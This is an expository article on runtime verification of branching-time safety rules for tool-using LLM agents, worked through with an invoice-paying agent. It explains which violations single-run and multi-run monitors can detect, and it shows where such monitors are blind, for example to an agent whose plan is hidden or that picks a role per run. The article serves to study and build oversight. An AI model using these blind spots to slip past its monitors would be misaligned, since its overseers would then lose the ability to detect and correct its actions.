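# Monitoring branching-time safety properties of AI agents by rerunning them

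## Agents, runs and properties about what could have happened

Runtime verification checks software while it runs. A program called a monitor reads the events of an execution, compares them with a formal specification and reports when the execution breaks it. Model checking, the better-known alternative, searches every state the system can reach, using a mathematical description of the whole system. It gives stronger answers, but it needs that description. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) lists the situations in which no such description is available: the model takes too many resources to build and analyse, its owner keeps it private, or the system's logic comes from machine learning and people understand it poorly.

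AI agents often fit all three descriptions. Here, an agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a database query or a bank transfer, and chooses each step by random sampling, so two executions from the same prompt can differ. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety rules for such agents. It found that runtime monitoring is the most mature enforcement strategy, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a plan.

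A typical rule concerns what an agent did. For example, the agent must authenticate the customer before it opens the order. Other properties concern what the agent could have done at some point, whether or not it did. Logicians call these branching-time properties, because several futures branch off from each point. One execution follows only one branch, so the natural remedy is to rerun the agent many times from the same prompt and pool the results. How much this helps depends on the property, what the monitor can observe and how strong a conclusion one wants.

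### The agent as a transition system

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models a language-model agent as a transition system, which is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with an event. Each state contains the model's input and output, the current tool call and its result, and a "tool state", meaning every variable that the tools read or change. The agent runs in a loop. The model produces an output from its input, the surrounding software extracts a tool call from that output, the tool runs and may change the tool state, and the software appends the result to the model's input. The session ends when an output contains no tool call.

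The state of an agent is everything that determines what it may do next, and it consists of the context, the settings and the environment. The context is all the text the model works from, including its own earlier reasoning. The settings include the model version, the sampling temperature and how random seeds are handled. The environment is everything the agent's tools can read or change, such as files, accounts, databases and other people's replies. The settings can determine whether there is any branching at all. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which the language models behaved deterministically only because the seeds had been set.

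An arrow from one state to another means that the step has some chance of happening, however small. The drawing doesn't show how likely the step is.

A monitor observes events rather than states, and an event records only a small part of what happened. For Kamath and colleagues, an event consists of the tool's name, its input, its output and a few readings of the tool state from just before the call. The tools' developers write special functions to provide those readings. One such function reports whether a refund would go to the customer's original payment method, but the monitor cannot see the rest of the order record. Much of the context may be hidden too. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can return a model's extended reasoning raw, as a summary or not at all, and OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries. Two states may therefore differ even when the events leading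 up to them match.

A run is one execution of the agent from its starting prompt and starting environment. A trace is the finite sequence of events recorded from a run so far. Current work on agents uses traces as its data. For example, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies runtime verification offline to tool-call traces from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC.

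### Two rules for an agent that handles invoices

Suppose an agent in an accounts department opens an invoice, an event called *read*. The agent then either asks a manager for approval (*ask*) or pays the invoice without asking (*pay*). Its owner might impose either of two rules.

The payment ban is that the agent never pays straight after reading:

[read][pay]ff

The either-or rule is that after reading, asking and paying outright are never both open:

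[read]([ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff)

A firm may be content for small invoices to go through without approval and still object to an agent that, given the same invoice and the same instructions, sometimes asks and sometimes doesn't. The either-or rule requires the facts of the case to settle whether a manager looks at the payment. It is weaker than the payment ban. Where paying outright is impossible, asking and paying outright cannot both be possible, so every agent that obeys the ban also obeys the either-or rule. Achilleos and colleagues use a formula of the same shape for a server that receives a query and then either services it or allocates memory.

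Here are two agents, each drawn as a transition system:

```
    System A                    System B

     start                       start
       |                        /     \
      read                   read     read
       |                      |         |
       a1                     b1        b2
      /  \                    |         |
    ask  pay                 ask       pay
     |    |                   |         |
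     a2   a3                  b3        b4
```

In System A, the agent reads the invoice and then samples its next step. In System B, the agent first samples a plan, either "get approval" or "settle directly", and writes it into its context. After the agent reads the invoice, the plan allows only one next step. The monitor does not see the plan. Both systems can produce exactly the same traces: the empty trace, *read*, *read ask* and *read pay*.

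### The logic

The notation belongs to the modal mu-calculus, a logic of "can", "must" and recursion over transition systems, which also goes by the name Hennessy-Milner logic with recursion. Francalanza, Aceto and Ingolfsdottir, in *Monitorability for the Hennessy-Milner Logic with Recursion*, chose it because it can express more than the widely used branching-time logics CTL and CTL\*, so results about it carry over to them. A formula stands for a set of states, namely those at which it holds. Writing ⟦φ⟧ for the set belonging to φ, the whole language is this:

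| Formula | Where it holds | The set ⟦…⟧ |
|---|---|---|
| tt | everywhere | all states |
| ff | nowhere | the empty set |
| φ ∧ ψ | where φ and ψ both hold | ⟦φ⟧ ∩ ⟦ψ⟧ |
| φ ∨ ψ | where φ or ψ or both hold | ⟦φ⟧ ∪ ⟦ψ⟧ |
| [α]φ | where every α-arrow leads to a state at which φ holds | all p such that p –α→ q implies q ∈ ⟦φ⟧ |
| ⟨α⟩φ | where at least one α-arrow leads to a state at which φ holds | all p such that p –α→ q for some q ∈ ⟦φ⟧ |
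| max X.φ | greatest fixed point | the union of all sets P with P ⊆ ⟦φ⟧, taking X as P |
| min X.φ | least fixed point | the intersection of all sets P with ⟦φ⟧ ⊆ P, taking X as P |

Since ff holds nowhere, [pay]ff holds only at states that no *pay* arrow leaves. It means "paying is impossible here", and its opposite is ⟨pay⟩tt, "paying is possible here". We can therefore also write the either-or rule as [read](⟨ask⟩tt ⇒ [pay]ff), which means that after any reading, if the agent can ask, it cannot pay.

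The arrows in these definitions skip steps that are not events of interest, such as a language model's private reasoning. Suppose an agent reads an invoice, reasons for a page, and then asks or pays depending on that reasoning. Both steps were still possible when it finished reading, so the agent breaks the either-or rule, just as System A does. Achilleos and colleagues reach the same result in the corresponding case for their server.

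We evaluate a formula from the inside out. In System A, state a1 has a *pay* arrow, so [pay]ff fails there. A *read* arrow leads from the start to a1, so the payment ban fails at the start. The ban fails in System B for the same reason, through b2. System A also breaks the either-or rule, because a1 has both an *ask* arrow and a *pay* arrow, so neither [ask]ff nor [pay]ff holds there. System B satisfies the rule, because [pay]ff holds at b1, which has no *pay* arrow, and [ask]ff holds at b2, which has no *ask* arrow.

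| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Payment ban, [read][pay]ff | fails | fails |
| Either-or rule, [read]([ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff) | fails | holds |

The same formulas also have a linear-time reading, in which they describe single traces instead of states. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) compares the two readings. On the linear-time reading, a trace satisfies [α]φ if it does not begin with α, or if the remainder after α satisfies φ. A trace can still violate the payment ban by beginning with *read pay*. But no trace can violate the either-or rule, because only one event can come immediately after *read*, and that event can't be both *ask* and *pay*.

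Most tools for agents check linear-time properties. Kamath and colleagues check each proposed tool call against the trace before the tool runs. In their tests on retail and airline tasks, this raised conformance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The method suits a rule like the payment ban. Dantas and colleagues likewise define a plan as safe when its single finite trace satisfies the formula, even when the formula comes from a branching-time logic. By that standard, no agent could break the either-or rule. *CaMeLoT* (2026) applies a branching-time logic, CTL, to agents, but it checks a plan the agent has already written, not the other plans the model might have written for the same request. One of its experiments used a fixed plan, with unsafe variants made by hand, to keep out the model's variability.

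Both invoice rules stop after one invoice. To cover an agent that works through a pile of them, the logic uses recursion:

max X.([read]([ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff) ∧ [read][ask]X ∧ [read][pay]X)

The variable X stands for the whole formula, evaluated again from the current state. The formula holds at a state if the either-or rule holds there and holds again after each invoice the agent deals with.

Greatest and least fixed points, written max and min, differ in how they treat circular justifications. Francalanza and colleagues illustrate this with a server that can repeatedly take a request and answer it, and can also close whenever it is waiting for a request. The formula ⟨req⟩⟨ans⟩X ∨ [cls]ff means roughly "either closing is impossible now, or the server can handle a request and then X holds". Closing is possible at the waiting state, so the formula can hold there only through X, and handling a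 request leads straight back to the waiting state. Under max, one starts from all states and removes those that fail. The waiting state stays because its justification may depend on itself. Under min, one starts from no states and adds those with independent support, so the waiting state is never added. The min version thus describes servers that can reach, after finitely many requests, a state where closing is impossible. The max version also holds for servers that can keep handling requests forever. Safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, typically use max.

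### Monitors and monitorability

In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) require a monitor to base each verdict on a finite part of the run and never retract it. The monitors of Francalanza and colleagues have three final states, *yes*, *no* and the inconclusive *end*. For single infinite traces, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) argue in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that "unknown" means the events so far do not yet settle whether the property holds, and is not a third truth value.

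For the payment ban, the construction of Francalanza and colleagues gives the monitor *read.pay.no*, which waits for *read*, then for *pay*, and then reports a violation. If some other event arrives, the monitor moves to *end* and stays there, which prevents false alarms. A monitor that skipped the unexpected event would still be waiting for *pay* after the sequence *read ask*, so it would report a violation when an agent asked before paying.

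We need definitions of correctness that cover several runs as well as one, and Achilleos and colleagues give such definitions. T(p) is the set of traces a system p can produce, and H is a finite set of traces collected from p.

- A monitor is sound for φ if, for every system p, whenever the monitor rejects some H ⊆ T(p), p violates φ.
- A monitor is complete for φ if, for every system p that violates φ, there is some H ⊆ T(p) that the monitor rejects.
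- A property is monitorable if some monitor is both sound and complete for it.

Soundness means no false alarms, and Aceto and colleagues call it "not negotiable". It must hold whichever system is being monitored, so a sound monitor must not raise an alarm on traces that a well-behaved system could also have produced. Completeness guarantees that a faulty system can produce traces that reveal the violation, but not that any particular batch of runs will include them. The monitor only observes the runs and cannot steer the system towards its faults.

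These definitions cover only violations. Francalanza and colleagues note that if a monitor had to detect every satisfaction as well as every violation, it could handle only the trivial formulas tt and ff. When a monitor has to detect only violations, a single run is enough for the payment ban but not for the either-or rule.

Other authors define monitorability differently. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), a property counts as monitorable if, after anything the monitor may have observed, some continuation would still produce a verdict. The property "failure never occurs, and success eventually does", an example from Aceto and colleagues, passes this kind of test because a failure can always still occur and refute it. It is not monitorable in the sense above, because a run that continues forever with neither failure nor success violates it, but no finite trace of that run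 proves the violation. AI researchers also use "monitorability" in a separate sense, for whether a model's written reasoning reveals its conduct. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) discusses that sense.

### What "certify" can mean

To certify an agent may mean any of three things, and they call for different evidence.

One is to refute a property with certainty, which a sound monitor does whenever it reports a violation. A single trace beginning *read pay* is enough to prove that the agent breaks the payment ban, whatever the agent does afterwards.

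Confirming a property with certainty requires knowing every choice open to the agent. Watching runs can't provide this knowledge, because the agent may do something new on the next run. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* illustrates what this can require. The method starts from a complete model of the environment. It queries the language model for its action in every state that its own choices can lead to, joins the answers into a Markov chain (a transition system with a probability on each arrow), and passes the chain to a model checker called Storm, which returns an exact result. This works for language models that keep no memory between steps, in environments small enough to explore, and the experiments also kept the seeds fixed. An agent acting freely on the internet with a growing context is far from meeting these conditions.

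The remaining sense is to bound a failure rate with stated confidence, as in "with 95% confidence, the agent pays outright in fewer than one run in a hundred". The 95% means that the procedure used to get the bound, if repeated many times, would give a false bound at most 5% of the time. Such a claim can be true of an agent that breaks the payment ban, since the ban excludes even an outright payment that happens once in a million runs.

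## What a single run can and cannot show

For some formulas, every violating system can produce a trace that no well-behaved system could have produced, so a sound monitor can reject it. For others, some violating systems never do, however long they run. In 2017, Francalanza and colleagues proved where the line falls. A formula of the modal mu-calculus is monitorable for violations from one run if and only if it is equivalent to a formula built from this grammar:

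θ ::= tt | ff | [α]θ | θ ∧ θ | max X.θ | X

The grammar leaves out ⟨α⟩, "or" and least fixed points. It includes the payment ban, [read][pay]ff, and also a version of the ban for a whole pile of invoices:

max X.[read]([pay]ff ∧ [ask]X)

Under this rule, the agent must never pay immediately after reading an invoice, no matter how many earlier invoices it has sent for approval. The either-or rule, [read]([ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff), contains an "or", and no formula in the grammar is equivalent to it.

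The theorem includes the word "equivalent" because a formula can contain an operator it doesn't need. For example, [pay]ff ∨ [pay][ask]ff means that paying is impossible or that asking is impossible after paying. The first half implies the second, so the formula is equivalent to [pay][ask]ff, which one run can refute.

A mirror-image grammar describes what one run can confirm:

π ::= tt | ff | ⟨α⟩π | π ∨ π | min X.π | X

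The formula ⟨read⟩⟨pay⟩tt means "the agent can pay straight after reading". It belongs to the grammar of formulas that a single trace can confirm, and a trace beginning *read pay* confirms it. Negating a formula in this grammar gives one in the grammar of formulas that a single trace can refute, and vice versa, so a proof about violations also yields one about satisfactions.

### Turning formulas into monitors and back

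To show that the first grammar is monitorable, Francalanza and colleagues build a monitor for each formula in it, piece by piece:

| Formula | Monitor | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| ff | no | reports a violation |
| [α]θ | α.m | waits for α, then runs m, the monitor for θ |
| θ₁ ∧ θ₂ | m₁ + m₂ | follows whichever of the two monitors fits the next event |
| max X.θ | rec x.m | runs m, and starts again on reaching x |

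The construction drops any part of a formula that reduces to tt, since that part contains nothing to refute. For the pile of invoices, it gives rec x.read.(pay.no + ask.x). This monitor waits for *read*. If *pay* comes next, it reports a violation, and if *ask* comes next, it waits for *read* again.

The monitors are sound because each rule for building them preserves soundness. If m reports only real violations of θ, then α.m reports only when some α-arrow leads to a state that violates θ, which violates [α]θ. A conjunction is violated whenever either half is. A recursive monitor reports after finitely many rounds, each using only the other rules.

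The difficult case in proving completeness is the greatest fixed point. Let S be the set of all states from which the invoice monitor can never reach *no*. From a state in S, every *read* must lead to a state with no *pay* arrow, because otherwise the monitor could reach *no*. Every *ask* after that must lead back into S, because the monitor has started again. So each state in S meets the condition [read]([pay]ff ∧ [ask]X) when X stands for S. The greatest fixed point is the union of all sets whose states meet this condition when X stands for the set itself, so it contains S. A state that violates the rule must therefore lie outside S, so some run from it brings the monitor to *no*.

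The definition of completeness requires only that a rejection be possible, so a monitor can flag a trace on one occasion and pass the identical trace on another. For example, someone might write the same rule as max X.([read][pay]ff ∧ [read][ask]X), which yields the monitor rec x.(read.pay.no + read.ask.x). On seeing *read*, this monitor takes one of its two branches, and if it takes the second, it will miss a payment. Francalanza and colleagues accept such monitors as correct, but point out that rewriting the formula first, here by merging the two [read] parts into one, removes the arbitrary choice.

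The other half of the theorem states that the grammar can express every monitorable property. The proof uses the table from right to left to turn monitors into formulas, with the inconclusive state *end* becoming tt. Every monitor that can reject but never accept has a matching formula in the grammar, and the systems it can reject are exactly those that violate this formula. If the monitor is sound and complete for a formula φ, then the same systems violate φ, so φ is equivalent to the matching formula.

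Suppose a monitor accepts after a trace t and rejects after a trace u. Some system begins by choosing whether to produce t or u. The monitor can accept this system on one run and reject it on another, so one of the two verdicts must be false. A sound monitor for a branching-time property therefore cannot be able to give both verdicts.

Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2021), in *The best a monitor can do*, use the same technique to prove more generally that, for any branching-time property, either no run can refute it or no run can confirm it. A tester therefore cannot expect a single run to be able to settle such a property either way.

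### Why the missing operators fail

A monitor's verdict depends only on the trace, so rejecting a trace means rejecting every system that can produce it. A formula is therefore not monitorable if some system violates it and each of that system's traces could also have come from a system that satisfies the formula. This argument works for each of the three missing operators.

Evidence of what an agent did can't prove that it was unable to do something else. The formula ⟨ask⟩tt means "the agent can ask for approval". Suppose a monitor for this formula rejects an agent that can't ask, based on some trace t. If we add an *ask* arrow at the start and change nothing else, the new agent satisfies the formula. It can still produce t, because adding an option never removes a trace, so the monitor would wrongly reject it too.

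A firm might require that an agent always be able to ask for approval after reading an invoice, written [read]⟨ask⟩tt. An agent that has lost access to the approval tool breaks this rule, but if it never tries the tool, its log can look the same as the log of an agent that had access and chose not to use it.

A single run cannot refute the least fixed point min X.[retry]X, which holds when the agent cannot go on retrying a failed call forever. An agent caught in a loop violates this formula, but however many retries the monitor has recorded, an agent that stops right after them would produce the same trace and satisfy the formula. A run can refute a fixed limit such as "The agent never retries more than five times in a row", which needs only [retry] and ff, because the sixth retry violates it.

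For "or", an example is [ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff, which is violated at a state where the agent can both ask and pay. A single run cannot show this violation. If the run continues with *ask*, an agent that can only ask would have produced the same trace and would satisfy the formula. The same holds for *pay* and an agent that can only pay. Putting [read] in front, as in the either-or rule, does not help, since the run still shows only one of the two events after *read*. Francalanza and colleagues give the corresponding argument that a monitor cannot confirm ⟨α⟩tt ∧ ⟨β⟩tt, because once it has seen one of the two events, it cannot "go back in time" to see the other.

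Their server formula, min X.(⟨req⟩⟨ans⟩X ∨ [cls]ff), combines these difficulties. It requires a reachable state where closing is impossible, either at once or after some answered requests. Consider a faulty server that can either close at once or accept a request and then hang without answering. It violates the formula, and it has only three traces:

- The empty trace could have come from a server that does nothing, which satisfies the formula because it cannot close.
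- The trace *req* could have come from a server that goes on to answer the request and then stops.
- The trace *cls* could have come from a server that could also have answered a request and reached a state where closing is impossible.

Each trace has a different innocent explanation, so no single one of them convicts the server.

Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, describe the obstacle as a limit of the kind of observation used. They call a kind of observation directed if any two observations of the same system can be merged into a third that refines both. Single traces of a branching system are not directed. For example, System A can produce both *read ask* and *read pay*, but no trace begins with both. Finite sets of traces are directed because two sets can be pooled, so several runs can refute some disjunctions that one run cannot.

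A related problem affects even rules that are monitorable in the sense used here. One example in Ciccone and colleagues is the property that no path from the start begins with event a. If a run begins with b, it cannot refute this property however long it continues, because the property concerns only the first event. Similarly, if the invoice agent starts by checking its email instead of reading the invoice, that run can no longer show a breach of [read][pay]ff.

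### Why properties of a single trace are easier

A linear-time property is a set of infinite traces, and the monitor tries to determine whether the current trace belongs to it. The usual notation is Linear-time Temporal Logic (LTL), which has operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually". The monitor sees only the beginning of the trace, but that is sometimes enough to decide. Amjad and colleagues call a finite prefix definitive for a property if every infinite continuation of it belongs to the property. Such a prefix proves that the trace satisfies the property, while a prefix definitive for the property's complement proves that the trace violates it.

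The three-valued version of LTL, called LTL₃, uses this idea to assign a verdict to each finite prefix t:

- T if every infinite continuation of t satisfies the formula
- F if every infinite continuation of t violates it
- ? otherwise

Properties differ in which of these verdicts they can ever receive:

| Property of the trace | When it becomes T | When it becomes F |
|---|---|---|
| The second event is a payment | at the second event, if it is a payment | at the second event, if it isn't |
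| No payment ever comes straight after a reading | never | at the first such payment |
| The agent eventually files a report | when it files one | never |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | never | never |

The first row shows a monitor that can soundly give either verdict, which is impossible for branching-time properties. The argument against such monitors combined two traces into one system. Two traces can't be combined into a single trace this way, because a trace has only one continuation. In *Adventures in Monitorability*, Aceto and colleagues identify the part of the logic for which a linear-time monitor can correctly report every satisfaction and every violation. In branching time, only the formulas tt and ff meet that requirement.

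To refute a linear-time property, a monitor must show that every continuation of the observed trace violates it. Refuting a branching-time property is harder because the monitor must show that every system that could have produced the trace violates it, including systems with options the run never used, and there are always more such systems to rule out.

The verdict on a linear-time disjunction cannot be computed from the verdicts on its halves. Suppose a means "the queue is empty". Before anything has happened, both halves of "eventually a, or eventually not a" have the verdict ?, but the whole formula is T, since the queue must be either empty or not at the next step. If b and c are unrelated conditions, both halves of "eventually b, or eventually not c" also have the verdict ?, and the whole formula is ? too. Amjad and colleagues solve this by taking the union of the two halves' sets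 of definitive prefixes, then adding any prefix whose every continuation falls within that union. They checked their proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. No similar method works for the either-or rule, because the trace doesn't contain the missing information.

Many practical LTL monitors use formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each new state into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. "Eventually a" stays as it is while a is false, and simplifies to "true" once a holds. Amjad and colleagues prove that the method gives exactly the LTL₃ verdicts if the monitor recognises every formula that has become trivially true or trivially false. A simplifier that uses less computation can miss some of these formulas at first, which delays the verdict but doesn't make it wrong. For example, "at the next step a, or at the next step not a" is true from the outset, but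 the monitor may need to see another state before reporting this. The formulas can also grow exponentially in bad cases, although simplifying at every step usually keeps them manageable.

A monitor can settle some linear-time properties on some traces but not on others. Ciccone and colleagues give the example of a property that holds if the trace starts with a and b eventually occurs, or if it starts with c and d occurs infinitely often. If the trace starts with a, a later b shows that the property holds, but if it starts with c, no finite observation can settle whether it does. Their monitor runs two approximations, one that preserves every possible "no" verdict and one that preserves every possible "yes". It stops when the first shows that it can no longer detect a violation and the second shows that it can no longer detect a satisfaction.

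### Monitors that may miss violations

For branching-time properties outside the grammar, a monitor can still be sound, but not complete. *The best a monitor can do* defines an optimal monitor for a property as a sound monitor that rejects every trace rejected by any other sound monitor for that property. Such a monitor may miss violations, but only those that no single trace could prove.

To build it, one first finds the strongest monitorable consequence of the property. This is the strictest property that follows from the original and has a sound and complete monitor. The monitor for this consequence is the optimal monitor for the original. For formulas of the mu-calculus, the procedure begins by rewriting the formula into a standard form in which conjunctions are tightly restricted. It then removes the missing operators one at a time:

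1. It replaces every subformula ⟨α⟩φ with tt.
2. It turns every least fixed point into a greatest one.
3. It pushes each "or" inwards. [α]φ ∨ [α]ψ becomes [α](φ ∨ ψ), while [α]φ ∨ [β]ψ, with two different events, becomes tt.

The order of the steps matters because the second could lose information if ⟨α⟩ were still present. For example, min X.⟨α⟩X holds nowhere, whereas max X.⟨α⟩X holds wherever the system can repeat α forever. Once the ⟨α⟩ parts are gone, a least fixed point and the corresponding greatest one agree on every system that has no infinite runs, and a finite trace can't show whether a run is infinite or long but finite.

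How much of a rule the procedure keeps depends on the rule. Suppose a firm requires that after an agent reads an invoice, it can ask for approval and then pay, but cannot pay immediately. This rule is written [read](⟨ask⟩⟨pay⟩tt ∧ [pay]ff). The procedure discards the requirement that the agent be able to ask and then pay, because one run cannot check it, and keeps the ban on paying immediately, which one run can check.

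A monitor can check somewhat less of a rule that separates duties, such as one requiring that the agent either can never approve an invoice or can never pay one. The rule's strongest monitorable consequence is that no run contains both an approval and a payment, so a single run with both proves a violation. An agent that can pick either role at the start of each run, and then sticks to it, also breaks the rule, but the optimal monitor never catches it.

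A single run can't show a violation of the either-or rule. The disjunction [ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff concerns two different events, so it becomes tt. This reduces the rule to [read]tt, which is true everywhere, so the optimal single-run monitor never reports anything. Better engineering can't change that, because the optimal monitor already uses everything a single trace could prove.

A single run can show more when combined with other knowledge of the system. Suppose a program has two components, and the rule is that the first must never write immediately after closing its file. The monitor records the first component closing its file, then the second writing, then the first writing. This run follows the rule, because the second component's write came in between. But if the two components are known to be independent, their writes could have happened in the other order, and the first component would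 then have written immediately after closing its file. The trace therefore proves that the system can break the rule, even though this run didn't. The same reasoning would apply to two AI agents working in parallel, if neither can affect the other through shared files, messages or rate limits. Independence is itself a branching-time property that no single run can establish, so it has to be known from the system's design.

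In the worst case, the procedure produces a formula whose size is doubly exponential in the length of the original, although Aceto and colleagues expect the last step to cause such growth only when disjunctions and modalities over the same event interact in an unusual way.

Achilleos and colleagues describe another option, recording more information in each event. If the trace recorded the step taken at each state and the other steps that were possible, a single run could reveal some branching. For a language-model agent, the log would have to include tool calls that the model might have sampled but didn't, which ordinary tool-call logs leave out.

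### What current agent monitors check

Most of the rules that temporal monitors check for agents have the form the theorem requires. One example is the rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before opening an order. If the only events are *authenticate*, *open* and *search*, the rule is max X.([open]ff ∧ [search]X). This forbids opening an order at the start or after any number of searches, but allows anything after authentication. The formula is in the grammar, so a breach always shows up in some finite trace.

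Kamath and colleagues' tool, Agent-C, enforces rules of this kind, and its 100% conformance score measures whether each trace follows them. If an agent asked for approval in one run and paid without asking in the next, on identical invoices, the score would fall only if one of the two traces broke a rule by itself.

The monitors that Kekatos and colleagues ran on AgentDojo and STAC use first-order temporal rules, which can refer to data as well as to kinds of event. For example, a rule could forbid a transfer to any account that the user had not named earlier. Such rules can describe what happened much more precisely, but they give no information about what else could have happened, because every value they refer to must still come from the one trace.

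Checking calls before they run has an advantage over checking logs afterwards, because it can enforce a rule even on branches nobody has observed. If every payment has to pass through a guard that blocks any payment straight after a reading, then the agent and guard together have no *pay* arrow there, and the payment ban holds on every branch of the combined system. This follows from the guard's code and the lack of any way around it, not from watching runs.

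A guard can enforce the either-or rule, although no single-run monitor can detect a breach of it. The guard could read the invoice amount from the *read* event, then allow only *pay* below a threshold and only *ask* above it. The amount then determines which step is allowed, whatever the model samples. But the firm has to choose the threshold itself. If it wants to leave that judgement to the agent and only check whether the agent judges consistently, it needs evidence from more than one run.

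## What several runs add

The either-or rule, [read]([ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff), forbids the invoice agent from having both *ask* and *pay* available after *read*. Suppose one run begins *read ask* and another begins *read pay*. Neither run alone proves a violation, but together they do if the agent was in the same position after *read* both times. Achilleos and colleagues work out when a monitor may assume that the position was the same and combine evidence from different runs.

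In this method, a monitor watches a run and may add a trace to a collection called a history. A small proof system then checks whether the history refutes the property. If it doesn't, the monitor watches another run. Every run starts from the system's initial state, not from a copy made partway through a run.

### Gathering the traces

The monitors come from formulas as in the single-run case, except that a conjunction becomes m ⊗ n and a disjunction, which single-run monitors could not handle, becomes m ⊕ n. For the either-or rule, this gives:

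read.(ask.no ⊕ pay.no)

Here, reaching *no* means only that the trace is worth keeping, whereas in a single-run monitor it meant a violation. The monitor adds the trace to the history and stops watching that run. While it gathers traces, it treats ⊗ and ⊕ alike, following both halves at once and dropping a half that cannot handle the next event. A run that begins *read ask* brings the left half to *no*, so the monitor saves its trace. Further runs that begin *read ask* add nothing to the history, nor do runs in which the agent checks its email first. The first run that begins *read pay* brings the right half to *no*, and the history then has two traces.

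Some rules need a longer trace whose beginning is already in the history. In that case the monitor discards the *no* and continues with whatever else it was following.

The framework distinguishes three kinds of step. External events, such as *read* and *pay*, appear in formulas. The monitor can record internal events, for example through a log entry showing which plan an agent has loaded, but formulas do not mention them. The monitor cannot record silent steps, so the framework requires that when a silent step and another step are both possible, taking either one does not prevent or alter the other. System B's hidden choice of a plan violates this requirement, because choosing "get approval" rules out paying. The drawing of System B therefore shows the choice as part of *read*, which has two arrows leading to different states.

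Finally, the user gives the monitor a list of deterministic events. An event is deterministic if, from a given state, it always leads to states with the same behaviour, even if the states themselves differ. For example, *read* is still deterministic if it sometimes leads to a state with one way to pay and sometimes to a state with two interchangeable ways to pay. The list is an assumption about the system, and the monitor does not check it.

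### The rules for rejecting a history

The proof system starts with the whole monitor, the whole history and a flag set to *true*. The flag records whether every event processed so far was deterministic, so once it becomes *false*, it stays *false*.

| Monitor | When it rejects the history H |
|---|---|
| no | when H contains at least one trace |
| α.m | when m rejects what remains after keeping only the traces that begin with α and deleting that α; the flag becomes false if α is not deterministic |
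| α.m, with an internal event γ in the way | when α.m rejects what remains after keeping only the traces that begin with γ and deleting that γ; the flag becomes false if γ is not deterministic |
| m ⊗ n | when m rejects H or n rejects H |
| m ⊕ n | when the flag is true, m rejects H and n rejects H |
| rec x.m | when m rejects H, with the whole loop put in place of x |

No rule lets the inconclusive monitor *end* reject anything. Because of the condition in the first row, a monitor never rejects a system it has not observed, even if the formula is ff, which every system violates.

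Suppose that *read* is deterministic and the history is {*read ask*, *read pay*}. The rejection of the either-or rule goes as follows:

```
1.  read.(ask.no ⊕ pay.no)   {read ask, read pay}   flag true
      delete read; read is deterministic, so the flag stays true
2.  ask.no ⊕ pay.no          {ask, pay}             flag true
      the flag is true, so ⊕ applies; both halves must reject
3a. ask.no                   {ask, pay}
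      keep the trace that begins with ask, delete ask
    no                       {empty trace}          rejects
3b. pay.no                   {ask, pay}
      keep the trace that begins with pay, delete pay
    no                       {empty trace}          rejects
```

The empty trace left at the end of each branch still counts as a trace, so the history at that point is not empty and *no* rejects it. If the history contained only *read ask*, step 3b would have no trace left and the derivation would fail. The actions *ask* and *pay* need not be deterministic, because no ⊕ comes after them.

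If *read* is not deterministic, the flag turns false at step 1 and the derivation stops at step 2. It should stop, because System A breaks the either-or rule and System B obeys it, yet they can produce exactly the same traces. Any history used to show that System A breaks the rule would also wrongly show that System B does. More runs would not help, because the systems differ in where they make the choice, and the traces do not record that. Putting *read* on the deterministic list rules out System B in advance.

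An earlier method, by da Silva and de Melo, merges the traces of several runs into a model of the system and then runs a model checker on that model. Achilleos and colleagues point out that this is unsound, since the merged model may violate properties that the real system satisfies. For instance, merging *read ask* and *read pay* at their common beginning produces System A even when the traces came from System B, a mistake that the flag prevents.

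Lengthening traces in the history or adding new ones never reverses a rejection, so the monitor can stop at the first history that refutes the property.

### Where the "or" stands

The flag begins as true because all runs start from the same state. A disjunction at the start of a formula therefore needs no deterministic events. For example, [ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff means that at least one of *ask* and *pay* is impossible as the agent's first step, and two runs refute it if one begins with *ask* and the other with *pay*.

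The same reasoning detects the agent that breaks the separation-of-duties rule by picking a role at the start of each run. It takes two runs to show this violation, one with an approval and one with a payment, whatever events came before the approval or payment. The disjunction is outermost in the formula, so the proof system applies the ⊕ rule while the flag is still true.

Moving the "or" also changes what a rule means. Compare these two:

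- [read]([ask]ff ∨ [pay]ff)
- [read][ask]ff ∨ [read][pay]ff

The second formula means that either the agent can never ask after reading, or it can never pay after reading. System B violates this formula because some of its runs begin *read ask* and others begin *read pay*. It satisfies the first formula only because it chooses between asking and paying before it reads. The second formula is stricter, and suits an owner who objects to any such difference between runs, whether the agent chooses before or after reading. Two runs can refute it without any assumption about *read*.

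### The enlarged fragment and its theorems

Achilleos and colleagues describe the formulas that their monitors can handle with rules that mirror the proof system. They write "true ⊢ φ" when φ is acceptable after deterministic events only, and "false ⊢ φ" when it is acceptable after some event that is not deterministic. With f standing for either flag:

- f ⊢ tt, f ⊢ ff and f ⊢ X always hold.
- f ⊢ [α]φ holds if φ is acceptable under the updated flag, which is true only if f is true and α is deterministic.
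- f ⊢ φ ∧ ψ holds if f ⊢ φ and f ⊢ ψ.
- true ⊢ φ ∨ ψ holds if true ⊢ φ and true ⊢ ψ. There is no such rule for false.
- f ⊢ max X.φ holds if f ⊢ φ with max X.φ put in place of X.

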